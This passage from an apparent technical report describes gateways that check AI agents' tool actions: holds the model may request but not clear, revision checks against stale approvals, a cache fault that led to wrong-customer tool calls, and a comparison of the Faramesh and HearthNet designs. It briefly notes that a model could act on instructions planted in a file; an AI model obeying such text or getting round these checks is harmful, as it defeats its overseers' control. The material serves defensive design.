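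The model can also notice trouble that the monitor doesn't test for. If it reads in a log that the backup disk is failing, it should be able to request a "hold". The gateway can apply the hold at once, because a mistaken one only delays the agent. But the gateway should never let the model issue itself a "clear", because the model could base it on an old message or on instructions somebody planted in a file.

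When the gateway refuses a batch, it should give the reason and what would change the answer. In the CapLease tests described earlier, agents finished far more tasks safely when they could plan around a refusal. Here the refusal might read "on hold until the monitor reports a complete backup", so that the model can stop retrying the batch and do something else.

### When an approval outlives the data it was for

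The gateway can apply every check described so far and still carry out an action that no longer makes sense, because the data have changed since somebody approved it. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes*. They use *consumer* for any component that uses a piece of information or a permission, such as the *dispatcher* that carries out an agent's tool calls. The information or permission has *consumer-time validity* if it is still valid when the consumer uses it.

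For permissions, they state two separate conditions. The dispatcher must refuse an action if somebody has withdrawn the permission. It must also refuse if the target has changed since the approval:

execute only if revision approved = revision now

One study tested an existing approval system for AI agents with live models. In the key case, one session read a file and queued a new version for approval. Before the dispatcher carried out the approved write, another session changed the file under a separate approval. The dispatcher then carried out the first session's write, erasing the second session's changes.

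The dispatcher checked who was acting, which file and operation the approval covered, and whether the approval was still in force. All of these checks passed, but it never compared the file's revision with the approved one. It would have refused the write if somebody had cancelled the approval. Nobody had, so better handling of cancellations could not have helped.

Only one of the eight live runs reached this situation, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how often. To test the check itself, the researchers built 300 fixed cases:

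| State of the file | Cases | Dispatcher without the revision check | Dispatcher with the revision check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed since the approval | 160 | Overwrote the newer version in all 160 | Refused all 160 |
| Unchanged | 40 | Applied all 40 | Applied all 40 |
| Changed, then approved again | 100 | Applied all 100 | Applied all 100 |

The last two rows matter because a dispatcher that refused everything would also have prevented the overwrites. In another 4,000 simulated runs with varying delays, the original dispatcher undid newer work 1,502 times. With the revision check, it never undid newer work or refused a valid write.

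Zhang and colleagues argue that a time limit on approvals can't replace this check. A short limit rejects carefully reviewed work, while a long one accepts an approval for a file that changed within seconds. As with the epoch check, the comparison and the write must happen in a single step.

The migration has this weakness too. Suppose the agent reads a customer's record at 14:00:00 and prepares the new layout. The customer changes their address at 14:00:04, and the batch arrives at 14:00:06. The backup is healthy and the lease is valid. The authority epoch is unchanged, because a new address doesn't affect what the agent may do. The batch therefore puts back the old address. To prevent this, each record needs its own state version, which the database compares with the one the agent read.

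The study found a related problem in the model's stored intermediate results, rather than in the text of its context. To save computing time, the software that runs a language model often keeps these results for a passage and reuses them when another user's prompt starts with the same passage. In one setup, based on the widely used program vLLM, the transfer of stored results broke off halfway, but the index still listed the whole passage as ready. The model then processed the next user's prompt with some of the results missing, and in all 10 runs it produced a correctly formatted tool call that named the wrong customer.

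The researchers recorded these calls without executing them, and their repair led to the correct customer in all 10 runs. A gateway can't detect this kind of damage in the model's stored results, but it can check that the customer named in a call matches the customer whose session produced it.

### Faramesh and HearthNet compared

Two published designs implement some of these checks in working software. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a barrier between an agent and its tools. The agent proposes an action, and Faramesh permits it, refuses it or defers it to a person. The tool acts only if it receives a signed decision for that exact action, so it does nothing if the decision never arrives.

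*HearthNet* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes language-model agents that control a home. Before a lamp or speaker changes, a chief agent issues a short lease that names the agent, the device, the permitted settings, an expiry time and the version of the home's shared record on which the decision was based. The software attached to each device should refuse a command if its lease is missing, has expired or refers to an outdated version. HearthNet also starts its models fresh for each message, using the current record instead of a growing conversation.

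| | Faramesh | HearthNet |
|---|---|---|
| Main protection | No action without a decision | No action on a stale or expired lease |
| Test setting | One computer with simulated tools | One home setup with four agents and about ten devices |
| Measured | All 200 timeouts and emergency shutdowns ended in refusal or deferral. None of 50,000 attempts under an outdated policy succeeded. | The system refused 5 of 5 stale commands and 5 of 5 expired or invalid leases, with no wrongful refusals. |
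| Specified or claimed | No action can ever avoid the check, across different organisations and types of agent | Every device refuses bad leases by itself, and unfinished tasks move safely to another agent after a crash |

Faramesh has the larger numbers, but they come from its developer's own test program. Fatmi also reports "coverage", the share of attempts that either had a valid decision or did not run, of 0.9993 in normal operation. Taken literally, this means about 7 in 10,000 attempts ran without a valid decision. Fatmi attributes the gap to faults that the test program introduced on purpose, but it seems at odds with the claim that nothing can avoid the check.

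Faramesh also carried out the action only once when 64 parallel workers sent the same request a million times. It recognises a repeat by the content of the action, so it might block a deliberate second payment of the same amount to the same person. CapLease avoids this by recording the user's confirmation along with the action.

HearthNet's trials used real devices and live models, but five refusals in five trials are weak evidence by themselves. If the trials were independent, a system that wrongly accepted 45% of stale commands would still pass all five about 5% of the time. The check is a simple comparison in code, so repeating the same trial adds little. Trials with different delays, restarts and changes of state would reveal more. In the published demonstration, the chief agent refused the old command before it reached a device, so the devices' own checks remain largely untested.

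Zhan and colleagues assume that agents may crash but are otherwise honest, and they exclude deliberate replays. They also do not explain which changes make a lease outdated. If any new entry in the shared record made a lease outdated, switching on a lamp could invalidate a command for the speaker. If only changes to the same device counted, the system might miss that somebody had come home and no longer wanted the heating off.

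Checking took little time in the reported measurements. HearthNet validated 95% of its leases in less than 0.01 milliseconds, while each run of a model took 1 to 5 seconds. Faramesh took a median of 2.2 milliseconds to reach and record a decision. A company could therefore check at the gateway and again at the database with little added delay. However, neither set of measurements covers a change that occurs between the check and the action.
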